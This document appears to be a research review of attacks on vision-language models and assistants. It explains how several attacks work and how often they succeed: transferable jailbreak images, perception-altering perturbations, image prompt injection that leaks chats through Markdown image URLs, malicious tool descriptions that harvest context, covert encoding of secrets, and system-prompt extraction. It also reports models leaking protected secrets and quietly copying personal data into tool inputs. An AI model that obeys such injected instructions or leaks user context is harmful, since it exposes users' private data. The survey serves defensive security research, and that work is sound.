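An attack image may fail to transfer because it exploits details of one model. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes UltraBreak, a method that uses only one surrogate model but is designed to keep the image from relying on such details.

While optimising the image, Cui and colleagues randomly shifted, rotated and resized it, and penalised abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels. This eliminates patterns that depend on exact pixel values but leaves larger shapes, some of which look like letters. The researchers argue that many models respond to these shapes in similar ways because developers train them all to read text.

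UltraBreak also defines its target by meaning. Behaviour Matching, the method from Bailey and colleagues, rewards one exact sequence of tokens. UltraBreak also rewards output whose word vectors are close to those of the intended answer, so many different ways of complying lower the loss. This makes the search easier, which helps offset the difficulty added by the random transformations.

The attacker also adds text to each request to push the model to comply. This text works on some models without any image, so the image's effect is the difference between the last two columns below. The figures are the share of harmful requests from the AdvBench benchmark that each model answered, as judged by a language model. The image was made using Qwen2-VL-7B.

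| Model | No attack | Added wording only | Added wording and image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B (surrogate) | 0.4% | 10.2% | 72.7% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 1.9% | 10.4% | 71.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 35.8% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B | 2.1% | 2.1% | 30.0% |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 21.4% | 91.2% | 92.9% |

On LLaVA, the wording accounted for nearly all of the compliance, but on the other three targets the image raised compliance by 28 to 62 percentage points. The largest gain was on another model from the surrogate's family, although Cui and colleagues note that the developers trained the two separately. GLM belongs to a different family, so family similarity can't explain all of the transfer.

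The answers were not always very useful. On a separate 0-to-1 scale of how specific and convincing a harmful answer is, LLaVA averaged 0.79, Qwen2.5-VL 0.27 and GLM 0.19. Refusals lower the averages, which explains some of the gap.

Cui and colleagues repeated the comparison with parts of the method removed. Without the constraints that favour shapes, the average over the four targets fell from 57.6% to 29.9%, barely above the 25.5% for wording alone. An ordinary optimised image again had almost no effect on models it was not optimised on. They also tested the toxic-sentence method of Qi and colleagues, which failed to transfer too. Across five target models it scored 5.6%, slightly less than the 6.0% with no attack.

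The results on commercial models are weaker. Cui and colleagues used a smaller set of requests without the most harmful ones, partly so that the providers would not block them.

| Commercial model | No attack | UltraBreak |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 26.0% | 38.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 28.0% | 42.0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 6.0% | 16.0% |

Judging by the percentages, each model received about 50 requests, so the attack gained only five to seven extra answers on each. The added wording may account for some of these, because the comparison is with the plain request. GPT-4.1 nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite are small, cheap models, and Claude 3 Haiku dates from 2024. In tests with open models of different sizes, Cui and colleagues found that larger targets were generally harder to jailbreak but that larger surrogates produced better images. These results don't show that UltraBreak would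 work on a flagship model, or that it would fail if the attacker used a much larger surrogate.

### Changing what the model sees

Attacks that make a model describe something that isn't in the image work on commercial models far more often than attacks that target the model's instructions or refusals. In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) altered 1,000 photographs so that a model would describe each one as a different, randomly chosen scene.

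Nie and colleagues built the images without querying the target models. They used three open versions of CLIP, a pair of networks trained to give matching pictures and captions similar vectors. The optimiser moves the photograph's vectors towards those of the target picture and its captions, and away from those of the original's captions. Earlier attacks of this type matched only the vectors from CLIP's last layer. Nie and colleagues found that several late layers hold similar information about meaning, and that some earlier ones resemble other models' encoders more closely than the last layer does, so they matched a range of late layers at once. They also randomly switched off parts of CLIP during optimisation, which discourages solutions that depend on the details of one network.

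The table shows success rates for six of the models at three perturbation budgets.

| Model | ε = 8/255 | ε = 12/255 | ε = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 52.0% | 64.0% | 77.2% |
| Claude 4.6 | 40.0% | 63.0% | 81.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 53.0% | 67.0% | 80.9% |
| Grok 4.3 | 57.0% | 72.0% | 85.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 59.0% | 71.0% | 83.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 25.0% | 67.0% | 79.7% |

Across ten models that Nie and colleagues call commercial, the average attack success rate at 16/255 was 77.1%. A few of these models, such as Qwen 3.5 and Kimi K2.5, have downloadable weights, but the closed-weight models GPT, Claude and Gemini were no more resistant than the others.

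The criterion for success here is much looser than in the exact-string test. The target model captions both the altered photograph and the target picture, and a language model rates the similarity of the two captions from 0 to 1. Any score above 0.5 counts as a success. That is enough for an attacker who wants the model to mistake a street for a market, but it gives no control over the words the model produces.

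Other tests in the paper depend less on this threshold. The attack cut six models' average accuracy on questions about pictures from 60.7% to 16.1%. Nie and colleagues also asked models to check photographs for violent, sexual, illegal or shocking content. GPT-5.5 detected 76.3% of the unsafe pictures before the attack and 9.1% after it, and Claude Opus 4.8's detection rate fell from 65.7% to 1.0%. Attacks on perception can therefore do harm without giving the model an instruction or jailbreaking it. Longer reasoning was not a reliable defence, and the attack's success rate on GPT-5.5 rose from 64% to 70% with high reasoning effort.

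Nie and colleagues tested AnyAttack for comparison, and it averaged only 2.1% on the ten commercial models. Liu and Lao used the same network to encode their target phrases in ordinary photographs, so its poor result here is another reason not to treat their 0.030% as typical of optimised images.

The contrast with jailbreaks probably comes from what the models have in common. Any useful vision encoder has to distinguish markets from streets, so different encoders are likely to represent such content in similar ways. Once the encoder represents an image as a market, the language model can describe a market without doing anything unusual. A jailbreak image, however, has to make the language model do something its developer trained it to avoid, and has to do so through a projector that differs from model to model.

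The two can overlap, because the scene that a model wrongly sees could contain writing, as in Ding and colleagues' attack, though the model might not obey that writing.

### Jailbreaks guided by the target's answers

Some attacks on closed models use more than a surrogate. *Jailbreak Connectivity* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, both much stronger than the models in the UltraBreak test. Its attack had a higher success rate than FigStep, which writes the request into the picture, by 24.7 percentage points on GPT-5.6 and 27.3 points on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

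Zhang, Hu and colleagues tested the idea that working jailbreak images form connected regions. They found two such images for the open model Qwen3-VL-8B and blended one into the other in 21 steps. With a straight blend, only 12 of the 21 images worked, and the failures were mostly near the middle. They then optimised a curved path between the same two images, and all 21 images along it worked. An attacker can therefore produce many different images, which are harder to block than a single one, and choose those most likely to work on other models.

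To make that choice, the attacker trains two small classifiers for each target model, using jailbreak images labelled with the target's responses. One predicts whether the target will answer or refuse when given an image, and the other predicts whether the answer will be harmful. The attacker doesn't need the target's weights but does need to query it, perhaps many times, which gives the provider a chance to notice. The method is therefore a black-box attack but not a pure test of transfer, so its results don't contradict Schaeffer and colleagues' finding. The results also compare one attack with another, so a gain over FigStep doesn't measure how much the optimised image adds to what the model would have answered anyway.

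### How far the results agree

Schaeffer and colleagues found that ordinary optimisation produces jailbreak images that work only on the models used to build them. Cui and colleagues got nearly the same result in their UltraBreak experiments when they removed the method's constraints. UltraBreak adds a way to steer the optimiser towards shapes that other models also recognise. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether better methods can make the images work on other models, and such methods evidently can, at least in part, on open models of seven to nine billion parameters.

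The size of the difference is hard to measure because the studies use different prompts and scoring. Cui and colleagues combine the image with persuasive wording and count the answers that a judge considers compliant, while Schaeffer and colleagues send the plain request and rate how useful the harmful answer is. Running UltraBreak on the Prismatic models and scoring the answers as Schaeffer and colleagues do would give a direct comparison.

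The theory of data space and representation space fits the failures to transfer well, but the successes are harder to explain. Nie and colleagues changed only pixels and still fooled models whose internals they had never seen. The theory's exception for models with similar geometry could explain this, and Nie and colleagues did measure some similarity between CLIP's late layers and the encoders of two open models. But in that case, using an image isn't enough to make an attack a representation-space attack. Whether an image attack transfers depends on which vectors it needs to change and how similar those are across models.

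There is still little evidence of transfer between models for the attack that would most worry a user, in which a third party's picture makes an assistant write an exact link or command. Bailey and colleagues' image never worked on the model they had held out. Liu and Lao tried their most successful picture on GPT-4o once, by hand, and the model mentioned distortion in the image and transcribed the original code correctly. Yang and colleagues' result of 66.36% in a black-box setting suggests that such attacks can transfer, but their attacker knows the user's question and the original picture in advance.

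## Images that make a model pass on its context window

An image that makes an assistant write a fixed link or command tells the attacker nothing about the user. To steal a conversation, a third party needs three steps to succeed. The image has to take control of what the model writes, the model has to copy private material from its context window into that output, and the copy has to reach the attacker. The chance of a leak is the product

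P(leak) = P(control) × P(copy, given control) × P(exit, given copy)

so a failure at any step prevents the theft. Most experiments measure only one or two of these factors.

### Why a third party needs an exit

An attacking user can read the model's reply, but a third party can't, so they need the application to send the data somewhere they can read it. One way is a tool call, in which the model writes a command to send an email and the application carries it out. Another is to put the data in a web address. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that requesting a web page sends its full address to the website, which commonly records it. If the address contains a summary of a conversation, the site's owner can read the summary in the log. Applications sometimes request addresses without a click, for example to display a picture inside an answer, so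 the user may notice nothing.

*AgentHijack* (2026) describes a similar chain for agents that operate a computer from screenshots. An attacker's image on a project page or technical blog matters only if its effect survives the screenshot, the model's generation, and the parsing and execution of the model's commands. A test that checks only the model's text can therefore overstate the danger.

### Copying a user's words into a command

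Bailey and colleagues tested whether an image could make LLaVA-13B write a command chosen by the attacker and copy the user's input into it. The command was for an imaginary email tool, with the attacker as the recipient, a fixed subject line and the user's input as the body. They used Behaviour Matching to build an image that would make the model produce a different command for each instruction in the training set. An output counted as a success only if the command had exactly the right form and the body contained the user's input word for word. Extra words in the body were acceptable, but a slightly wrong tool name was a failure.

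| What the attacker could change | Fixed sentence | User's input in an email command |
|---|---|---|
| Every pixel, by up to 2/255 | 0% | 0% |
| Every pixel, by up to 4/255 | 94% | 80% |
| Every pixel, by up to 8/255 | 99% | 73% |
| Every pixel, by up to 16/255 | 99% | 90% |
| Every pixel, by up to 32/255 | 100% | 96% |
| Every pixel, no limit | 100% | 100% |
| Square in a fixed place, 60 pixels wide (7% of the picture) | 95% | 4% |
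| Square in a fixed place, 80 pixels wide (13%) | 100% | 79% |
| Square in a fixed place, 100 pixels wide (20%) | 100% | 92% |
| Square in a random place, 160 pixels wide (51%) | 98% | 0% |
| Square in a random place, 200 pixels wide (80%) | 99% | 36% |
| Optimised text, no picture | 13.5% | 0% |

As in the refusal test, a larger budget should never give worse results, so the fall from 80% at 4/255 to 73% at 8/255 means the optimiser failed to find better images. A longer search might raise the figures.

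The gap between the two columns is widest when the attacker controls only part of the picture. A square covering 7% of the picture made the model output the fixed sentence almost every time but almost never made it produce a working copy. An advertisement in a known position would have to be about twice that size to make the model copy the user's words most of the time. If its position varied, the attack succeeded only 36% of the time even when the advertisement filled four-fifths of the picture, so this attack is much less practical against an assistant that reads screenshots.

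The attack also works with other photographs and output formats. Bailey and colleagues repeated it with five random photographs at 32/255. Each time, the model had to copy the user's input with two random dictionary words before it and two after. The average success rate was 90%, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. LLaVA can't have learned those nonsense templates in training, so they must have come from the images.

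The 0% for optimised text is poor evidence that text can't make a model copy its context, because the attack again had only 32 tokens and searched for token strings, not for a well-worded request. The outputs often contained correct pieces of the command, such as the tool's name, but failed to fill in the rest and ended in stray tokens. On average they were about 94 single-character edits from the target, compared with 12 for the fixed sentence.

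### Why copying is harder than repeating a sentence

To make a model copy the user's question into its output, an image has to keep the model attending to the question, because the model must find the right token there at each step. An image that forces a fixed sentence can succeed by making the model ignore the question.

The image also has to make the model write fixed text (the tool's name, the recipient and the subject), then switch to copying from the user's input, and close the command when the input ends. Bailey and colleagues attribute the lower success rates to this combination of a character-perfect template and variable content. The attacker makes the image before the user types anything, so it can't contain the user's words and can only trigger the model's existing ability to copy.

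The model is less likely to copy a long text perfectly. Suppose the command and the user's instruction together come to 40 tokens, and errors are independent and equally likely at every token. A 96% success rate then means that the model gets each token right about 99.9% of the time, and it would copy a 2,000-token conversation perfectly only 0.96⁵⁰ ≈ 13% of the time. A conversation with two wrong words is still worth stealing, but if the command contains a wrong character in the recipient's address, the attacker won't receive the conversation.

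The scoring was also lenient because Bailey and colleagues compared strings and did not run the command. The body was in single quotation marks, so in many real command formats an apostrophe in the user's message would end the body early and the command would fail.

The attack's name, "leak context", suggests more than the experiment tested. The contexts were short, self-contained instructions from the Alpaca dataset, without earlier turns, uploaded documents or a developer's hidden system prompt. The experiment shows that an image can make a model copy the user's latest message, but not whether it can make the model copy a password from ten turns earlier or a document the user uploaded. The attack was also white-box.

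Other work covers parts of what is missing. Aichberger and colleagues built desktop images that made a working agent run code, but the code was the same every time. *Repeat-After-Me* (2026) reports that visual prompt injection can draw exact outputs, corresponding to harmful actions, from frontier models that outsiders can reach only through an API, and that earlier visual attacks are much less effective at this. Evidence of control over closed models was scarce before. But if the attacker chooses the whole output in advance, the model doesn't have to copy anything private from its context.

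### The GPT-4V demonstration

As early as October 2023, an attack using ordinary written text in an image completed all three steps on ChatGPT, to which OpenAI had recently added GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images. *Multi-modal prompt injection image attacks against GPT-4V* (Willison, 2023) describes a video by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, who typed a snippet of private conversation into ChatGPT and then uploaded a picture of a cartoon robot with instructions in its speech bubbles.

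The instructions told the model to summarise the conversation and put the summary into the address of a picture on Rehberger's server. The model wrote that address in Markdown, a text format that chat applications use for headings, links and pictures. When ChatGPT tried to display the picture, it requested that address, and the server logged the encoded summary.

This attack avoided the difficulty that Bailey and colleagues faced because its instructions asked for a summary. The model could therefore shorten and reword a long conversation without making the attack fail. It had to reproduce only the beginning of the address exactly, and it could read that in the picture.

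The evidence is a single recorded demonstration, with no success rate. The victim would also have had to upload a picture containing readable instructions. The Decoder's *To hack GPT-4's vision, all you need is an image* points out that an attacker could hide the instructions. In another early demonstration, Riley Goodside had made GPT-4V obey off-white text on a white background, which a person would not see. The Decoder presents using hidden text in this attack as a possibility and does not report a test. The clearest later case of image-triggered theft is Trail of Bits' use of image scaling to steal calendar data.

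### What OpenAI changed

Rehberger reported this method of sending data out to OpenAI in April 2023, months before he used it with an image. It works with any instruction that reaches the model, whether in a picture, a web page or a document. Microsoft had the same problem in Bing Chat and fixed it in May 2023 by generally preventing the page from loading outside images, according to *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a post on Rehberger's blog, Embrace The Red.

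OpenAI made its first change in December 2023, when ChatGPT's web application began checking with an OpenAI server that an image's address was safe before displaying the image. Willison (2023) welcomed this, but found it odd that OpenAI checked addresses individually instead of blocking all external images. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability* reports that the iPhone application had no such check at first, and that small amounts of text could still get past the web application's check.

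Embrace The Red's *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection* says that the bypasses Rehberger reported in October 2024 still worked against the check the following year. By then, ChatGPT had begun to place a record of the user's recent conversations in its system prompt, so an injected instruction could expose earlier chats as well as the current one.

OpenAI added further protections around August 2025 and described its current approach in January 2026. ChatGPT loads an address automatically only if OpenAI's web crawler has already found that exact address on the public web. The crawler has no access to users' conversations, so an address newly assembled from private text should not be in its index. Otherwise, the assistant looks for another source, or the user sees a warning and decides whether to load the address. OpenAI rejected a list of trusted websites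 partly because many legitimate sites can redirect visitors elsewhere.

Rehberger calls this a significant improvement but not a complete solution. The model can still leak a little information by choosing among addresses that are already public, and every part of the product has to use the check. The check blocks a particular kind of request but does not make the model less likely to obey text in a picture, which is the first step of the attack. OpenAI treats it as one layer of protection among several.

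Other products could leak data in similar ways in 2026, though neither case below depended on an attack image. Willison (2026) describes an attack that extracted a user's name, home city and employer from Claude. Anthropic fixed this by stopping Claude's web-fetching tool from following links in pages it had fetched. Willison also reports that Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could email the user's own inbox without approval, and that pictures embedded in those messages could leak data when displayed.

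A model could also leak its context through a picture it generates, if the user later shares that picture. *The Poisoned Conversation* (2026) studied models that both read and create images, and found that earlier conversation generally had little influence on later pictures when nobody had tampered with the model. To make the leak usable, the attacker had to fine-tune the model, which someone who can only supply an input image can't do. A trigger in the chat then caused the model to hide a watermark in a normal-looking picture, from which the attacker could learn whether a chosen sensitive attribute had come up.

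### Personal data inside the picture

Private data can also be in the image itself, as it often is in screenshots and scanned forms. *VisualLeakBench* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested how readily four commercial models transcribe such data. It used 500 pictures of sticky notes with invented passwords, card numbers, birth dates and similar details. Each picture came with a message saying that the note was the user's own and that they couldn't read their handwriting.

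| Model | Wrote out the data | With a system prompt against it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 74.4% | 2.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 60.6% | 60.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 38.2% | 0.0% |
| Grok-4 | 20.4% | 0.0% |

The researchers count each of these answers as a successful attack, but someone who uploads a photograph of a note can usually read it already. Another version of the message said that the user had a visual impairment, and many people would want a model to help such a user. The figures therefore measure how readily a model transcribes personal data, which is a problem mainly when the transcript is sent somewhere else. In 331 of 372 cases, Claude added a warning after writing out the data, but the warning is useless if another program consumes the answer.

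Gemini and GPT-5.2 disclosed the data much more often when it was typed text than when it was in a picture. When the researchers sent 48 of the requests as typed text, Gemini disclosed the data 89.6% of the time and GPT-5.2 66.7% of the time. Gemini failed to follow the protective system prompt only on the artificial sticky notes. On 24 real screenshots, the same prompt reduced its disclosures from 50% to zero.

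In a second paper also titled *VisualLeakBench*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested a situation closer to a real leak. They gave newer models a tool and an ordinary task, either saving useful details from a picture as a note or forwarding them to a company's operations inbox. The models put personal data from the picture into the tool's input in 78.8% of runs (309 of 392). They rarely repeated the data in the visible reply, so a user watching the chat would usually have missed the disclosure.

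How often the models copied the data depended heavily on the tool. Claude Opus 4.7 copied it into 95.7% of its notes but only 40.0% of its emails. With a web search tool, the rate across all four models was 1%, perhaps because a card number isn't useful in a search query. A system prompt against copying personal data cut the rate for notes and emails from 78.8% to 2.0%, mostly because the models didn't use the tool at all in 94.2% of runs.

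This experiment measured only the copying step, using a legitimate instruction instead of a hijack. No attacker took part, and the inbox belonged to the company. Copying was the normal outcome because the task called for it, so an attacker might only need to change where such notes or emails go.

### A malicious tool as entrance and exit

An attacker can also steal an agent's context through the description of a tool. *ContextLeak* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied tools that users install without knowing they are malicious. The theft works only if the agent chooses the tool and passes it the context as input, and the tool's code then sends that input to the attacker. These conditions closely match the three steps for images, except that a malicious tool needs no separate way to get the context out, because whatever the agent passes to it is already in the attacker's program.

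Jia and colleagues argue that earlier attacks neglected the copying step. They trained a language model by trial and error to write tool names and descriptions, using simulated users as practice targets. A description scored zero if the agent ignored the tool; if the agent chose it, the description received one point plus a score for how completely the agent passed on the context. The resulting descriptions present the tool as necessary for the work and as needing the user's information to function correctly.

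An agent built on Qwen-3-8B chose such a tool for 89% of test users when the target was the conversation history. The text it passed on scored 0.85 on a scale where 1 is a word-for-word match. A rival method designed mainly to get a tool chosen reached 83%, but its copies scored only 0.54. Getting a tool chosen therefore doesn't guarantee a good copy, and attackers can improve the two separately.

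The descriptions also worked on models not used in the training. GPT-5.1 chose the tool for 67% of users and then copied the history with a score of 0.91. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose the malicious tool in 22 of 100 test cases, with an average score of 0.77 in those cases. Jia and colleagues measured how often the models chose the tool and how well they copied the history, but left the step of sending it to techniques from earlier work.

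These results involved no images, but they help explain the leak-context experiment. Capable models copy whole conversations quite accurately when a plausible description provides a reason for it. LLaVA probably scored low with small attack regions more because copying is hard to trigger through pixels than because the copying itself is hard, although LLaVA is also an older and weaker model.

### Secrets in ordinary answers

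A model can reveal something about its context without copying any of it. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) put a random number in the context of eight commercial models and told them to keep it secret. All eight refused to reveal it when asked directly. The researchers then made harmless requests, such as one for a list of four-digit numbers, and trained a small language model to guess the secret from the answers.

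On Claude Opus 4.6, the most vulnerable model, the best of many combinations of request and guessing method got four-digit secrets exactly right 82% of the time, compared with 0.01% by chance. The best figure for Gemini 3.1 Pro was 44%. GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast leaked nothing at that length.

Fairoze and colleagues think that the models leak because they avoid the protected number. They measure this avoidance, which they call suppression, as

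1 − P(secret) / P(uniform)

where P(secret) is how often the secret appears among the numbers of that length that the model produces, and P(uniform) is how often it would appear if every number were equally likely. A value of 1 means that the model never writes the secret. Suppose that the secret is 47 and the model produces 1,000 random two-digit numbers. If all 100 possibilities were equally likely, 47 should appear about ten times, so its complete absence would point to the secret. This simple method would need far more output for four digits, with 10,000 possibilities, so the trained guesser must also pick up subtler patterns.

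Some tests supported the explanation. When the researchers placed several numbers in the context and told the model to protect one, they could recover only that one. A more emphatic instruction to keep the secret made Claude Opus 4.6 leak more, raising the share of digits guessed correctly from 5% to 64% (chance is 10%). Suppression also correlated strongly with leakage across the eight models, but mostly because it differed between the models that leaked and those that didn't.

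The attack works only if the attacker knows which model is in use and how long the secret is, and can question the system that holds it and see the answers. The system also has to name the value it is protecting. Open-ended requests revealed almost nothing about the numbers. In a related test, a classifier had to detect whether a particular personal fact had been in Claude's context during a routine writing task. It flagged 64% of the facts that were present and wrongly flagged 32% of those that were absent. The data came from a single user profile.

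Fairoze and colleagues achieved more with an active attack on a simulated personal assistant whose files contained a nine-digit US Social Security number. They injected a text instruction to encode the digits in a countable feature of the assistant's reply. The attack recovered all nine digits in 52 of 70 trials on Claude Opus 4.6 and 29 of 70 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. A filter that looks for the number itself would have missed the encoded version, although Claude also wrote the number openly in nearly every trial. The digits left in the assistant's ordinary reply, which an outsider receives whenever the assistant answers their messages.

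### What an image adds

The thefts through web pages, tools and ordinary replies didn't need an image. An image gives an attacker another way to carry out the first step, getting instructions into the model. It doesn't give access to more of the context than injected text would, or create a way to send data out that the application lacks.

Images give an attacker some advantages over text. A filter on typed text misses wording inside a picture, as OpenAI acknowledged in GPT-4V safety documentation quoted by The Decoder. People also share photographs that contain instructions, though they would never share them if the same instructions were typed below. An agent that works from screenshots takes in every picture on the page.

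*Repeat-After-Me* reports that visual prompt injection can make a text injection succeed where the text alone fails. A defence tested only against text could therefore look stronger than it is.

An image may also be useful because its effect can be delayed, as with Schlarmann and Hein's pictures, which changed a recommendation later in the conversation. Combining their method with the email command could, in principle, produce an image that takes effect only after the user has typed something worth stealing. However, the image would have to make the model copy variable text after a long and unpredictable conversation, which neither Schlarmann and Hein nor Bailey and colleagues attempted.

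## Whether images help to extract system prompts

A system prompt sits in the same context window as the conversation, so a model can copy either into its answer. Here the attacker is usually the user, who can read the answer directly and so doesn't need a way to send the data out. *System Prompt Extraction Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (Das, Amini and Wu, 2025) describes the ideal attack as a request that makes the model certain to answer with the exact text of its system prompt. Nothing in how models generate text rules this out.

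Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026) say in *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* that the labels marking text as the developer's or the user's are only conventions, so an instruction to keep the prompt secret works only as far as training makes the model obey it. Developers can also add a filter that searches finished answers for pieces of the prompt. Das and colleagues think extraction works mainly because developers train models to follow users' instructions, and a request to repeat text is an instruction. Willison made the same point about injected instructions in 2023.

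### A random picture and a fuller prompt

The main direct evidence that images help to extract a whole system prompt comes from GPT-4V. In *Jailbreaking GPT-4V via Self-Adversarial Attacks with System Prompts*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2023) asked the model to complete a made-up conversation in which the assistant had started to reveal its prompt. They included a picture with the text, but it could be any picture. They report that this worked 72% of the time.

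They also noticed that the model's answers changed markedly when they uploaded a picture. Without one, it seemed unable to access the complete system prompt. They attributed this to some unidentified feature of GPT-4V that they couldn't investigate from outside.

The 72% is hard to interpret because Wu and colleagues don't give the number of trials or a success rate without a picture. If they ran 25 trials, the smallest number that gives exactly 72%, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 52% to 86%. They also had no copy of the real prompt to compare with the answers, because OpenAI kept it private.

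A disabled safeguard probably doesn't explain why the picture led to the more complete prompt that Wu and colleagues describe. Some older open models refuse less often when a picture accompanies a request, but weaker refusal should make the model reveal the same prompt more often, rather than reveal more of it. A filter on typed text can't explain the difference either, because the instructions were typed and a filter could check them with or without the picture.

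It seems more likely that the product added instructions about images only when the user uploaded one. Applications can assemble a system prompt from parts, and rules on identifying people in photographs are only useful when a conversation includes photographs. The picture would then have given the model more text to reveal without making it more likely to reveal it. This fits Wu and colleagues' impression that the model couldn't access the complete prompt without a picture, but they didn't test it. Alternatively, the product might have sent requests with pictures to a different version of the model, or the model might have invented the extra text because it was given a picture and asked for a long answer.

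A fairly simple experiment could separate these explanations. A researcher would give a vision-language model a fixed system prompt and send the same typed request with no picture, with a blank picture and with a photograph. If the model revealed the system prompt more often with a picture, the picture must have affected its behaviour.

### What typed requests already achieve

Attackers can extract a system prompt with text alone in many ways. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) lists methods ranging from handwritten requests to programs that learn by trial and error. An image helps an attacker only if it works better than these methods or works where they fail.

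Das and colleagues measured how well typed requests extract prompts that the researchers already know. They gave five models prompts from three public collections and tried three kinds of request. One gave the model step-by-step instructions, another showed it examples of the desired answer, and the third placed the real request between harmless questions. They counted an attack as a success if the cosine similarity between the answer and the prompt, a measure of how close the two are in meaning, was at least 0.9. The table shows the success rate of the best request for each model and collection, with no protection added to the prompts.

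| Model | Short task prompts | Short role prompts | Longer prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 (8 billion parameters) | 99.0% | 98.0% | 93.0% |
| Falcon-3 (7 billion) | 95.2% | 85.1% | 75.5% |
| Gemma-2 (9 billion) | 87.8% | 83.5% | 89.4% |
| GPT-4 | 98.5% | 99.2% | 87.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 67.5% | 40.9% | 80.0% |

Das and colleagues conclude that short prompts are more vulnerable than long ones in every model, but their own figures show that Gemma-2 and GPT-4.1 leaked the longer prompts most often.

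Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask*, attacked 41 newer models, including GPT-5.2-codex, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, without knowing their prompts. They used a coding agent that chose from 28 strategies, half of them single messages and half longer conversations. For each model, the agent picked the strategy with the highest value of

r̄ₛ + √(2 ln N / nₛ)

where r̄ₛ is the success rate of strategy s so far, nₛ is the number of times the agent has tried it, and N is the total number of attempts. The first term favours strategies that have worked, and the second gives rarely tried ones a chance.

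Zheng and colleagues report success on all 41 models. A single request asking the model to reflect on its own guidelines was enough for 33 of them. Closed models took 4.8 turns of conversation on average, compared with 2.4 for open ones.

However, an extraction counted as a success if the model's answers to repeated and differently worded attempts had an average similarity to each other of at least 0.7. The success rate falls to 73.2% at a threshold of 0.8 and to 46.3% at 0.85. Only xAI's Grok gave actual prompt text. Of the extractions, 29% were detailed descriptions and 68% contained little more than the model's identity and general principles.

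In a separate test with a known prompt of 1,168 tokens, the agent's best answers after three attempts scored 0.73 to 0.81 for similarity to the real text, depending on the model. None would have met Das and colleagues' threshold of 0.9, although the two studies may have used different software to measure similarity.

The planted-secret test by Serpa and colleagues is stricter. They put a random string of 16 letters and digits in the system prompt of 363 text models and told each model never to reveal it. An AI agent, directed by a human researcher, then tried to talk the model into revealing it. Only the exact string counted as a success, and 296 of the models (82%) produced it at least once. A lucky guess is practically impossible, because there are about 5 × 10²⁸ such strings.

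One success was enough, so the 82% doesn't show how often a typical request works. The other 67 models may not be resistant, because the researchers had discarded 17 and still had 50 in the queue. The test also shows only that a model can leak a protected string, which doesn't establish that it would repeat a whole prompt.

### Telling a real prompt from an invented one

When asked for its system prompt, a model can invent a convincing one, because its training data probably includes many system prompts and descriptions of AI assistants. An open model reached through an API may not have a hidden prompt unless the company running it has added one.

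Zheng and colleagues unintentionally give a good example when they explain their scoring. Two strategies each get an answer from the same model. Both answers say that a certain company made the model, that it tries to be helpful, harmless and honest, and that it refuses harmful or illegal requests. Their similarity is 0.891, so the method counts them as a genuine extraction. But almost any assistant could have written both answers without a system prompt.

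Agreement between attempts shows that a model describes itself consistently, but the description may come from its training rather than its system prompt. Eleven of the 41 models passed the agreement test but named the wrong developer, most often OpenAI, and six of these never named the right one in repeated attempts. A developer is unlikely to have put a rival's name in its own system prompt. Zheng and colleagues attribute the mistakes to training on text from other companies' models.

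Comparing an extracted prompt with one that the developer has published provides better evidence. Zheng and colleagues' version of Grok's prompt had a similarity of 0.89 with the text xAI released. For one component of Claude Code, their version had a similarity of 0.94 with text that other people had recovered from the software package. These checks support the detailed extractions but provide little evidence about the 68% that contained mostly generic statements. A later model might also reproduce a published prompt from its training data.

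Zheng and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.94 between how much attempts agreed with each other and how similar they were to the true prompt. That result comes from tests where a prompt existed, so it doesn't show what the agreement score would be for a model without one.

A planted prompt avoids these problems because the researchers wrote it themselves and know exactly what the model should reveal. If it contains a random string, the string can't have come from training. Even then, the result depends on how the researchers compare the texts. Suppose a hotel's chatbot has this system prompt:

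*You help guests of the Hotel Linde. Never offer a discount above 15%.*

The table shows scores for four possible answers. "Exact match" means the answer equals the prompt, and "substring match" means the answer contains it. The last column gives the number of the prompt's 13 words that appear in the answer in the same order. A common measure called Rouge-L is based on this count.

| Answer | Exact match | Substring match | Words in order |
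|---|---|---|---|
| "Here is my prompt:" followed by the full text | No | Yes | 13 |
| The full text, but with 50% instead of 15% | No | No | 12 |
| "I assist people staying at the Hotel Linde and may not cut prices by more than 15%." | No | No | 4 |
| "You are a helpful assistant. Never offer medical advice." | No | No | 3 |

All four fail the exact-match test, though the first reveals everything and the third reveals everything useful. Counting words scores the accurate paraphrase barely above the invention in the last row. A measure of meaning would probably score the first three highly, but it could easily miss that the second gets the one number a customer might want to know wrong.

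Published success rates also depend on the measure used. On the short role prompts, Das and colleagues' step-by-step request succeeded 98.0% of the time on Llama-3 by similarity and 87.4% by exact match. On Falcon-3, the rates were 85.1% and 71.5%. Exact match suits a password or a planted string, while similarity works better for a set of rules, provided someone also checks the details.

### Images tested against planted text

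No published study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have placed a known system prompt in a vision-language model and measured how much of the full text an image could recover. *Repeat-After-Me* came closest, testing whether images could extract particular facts from a system prompt.

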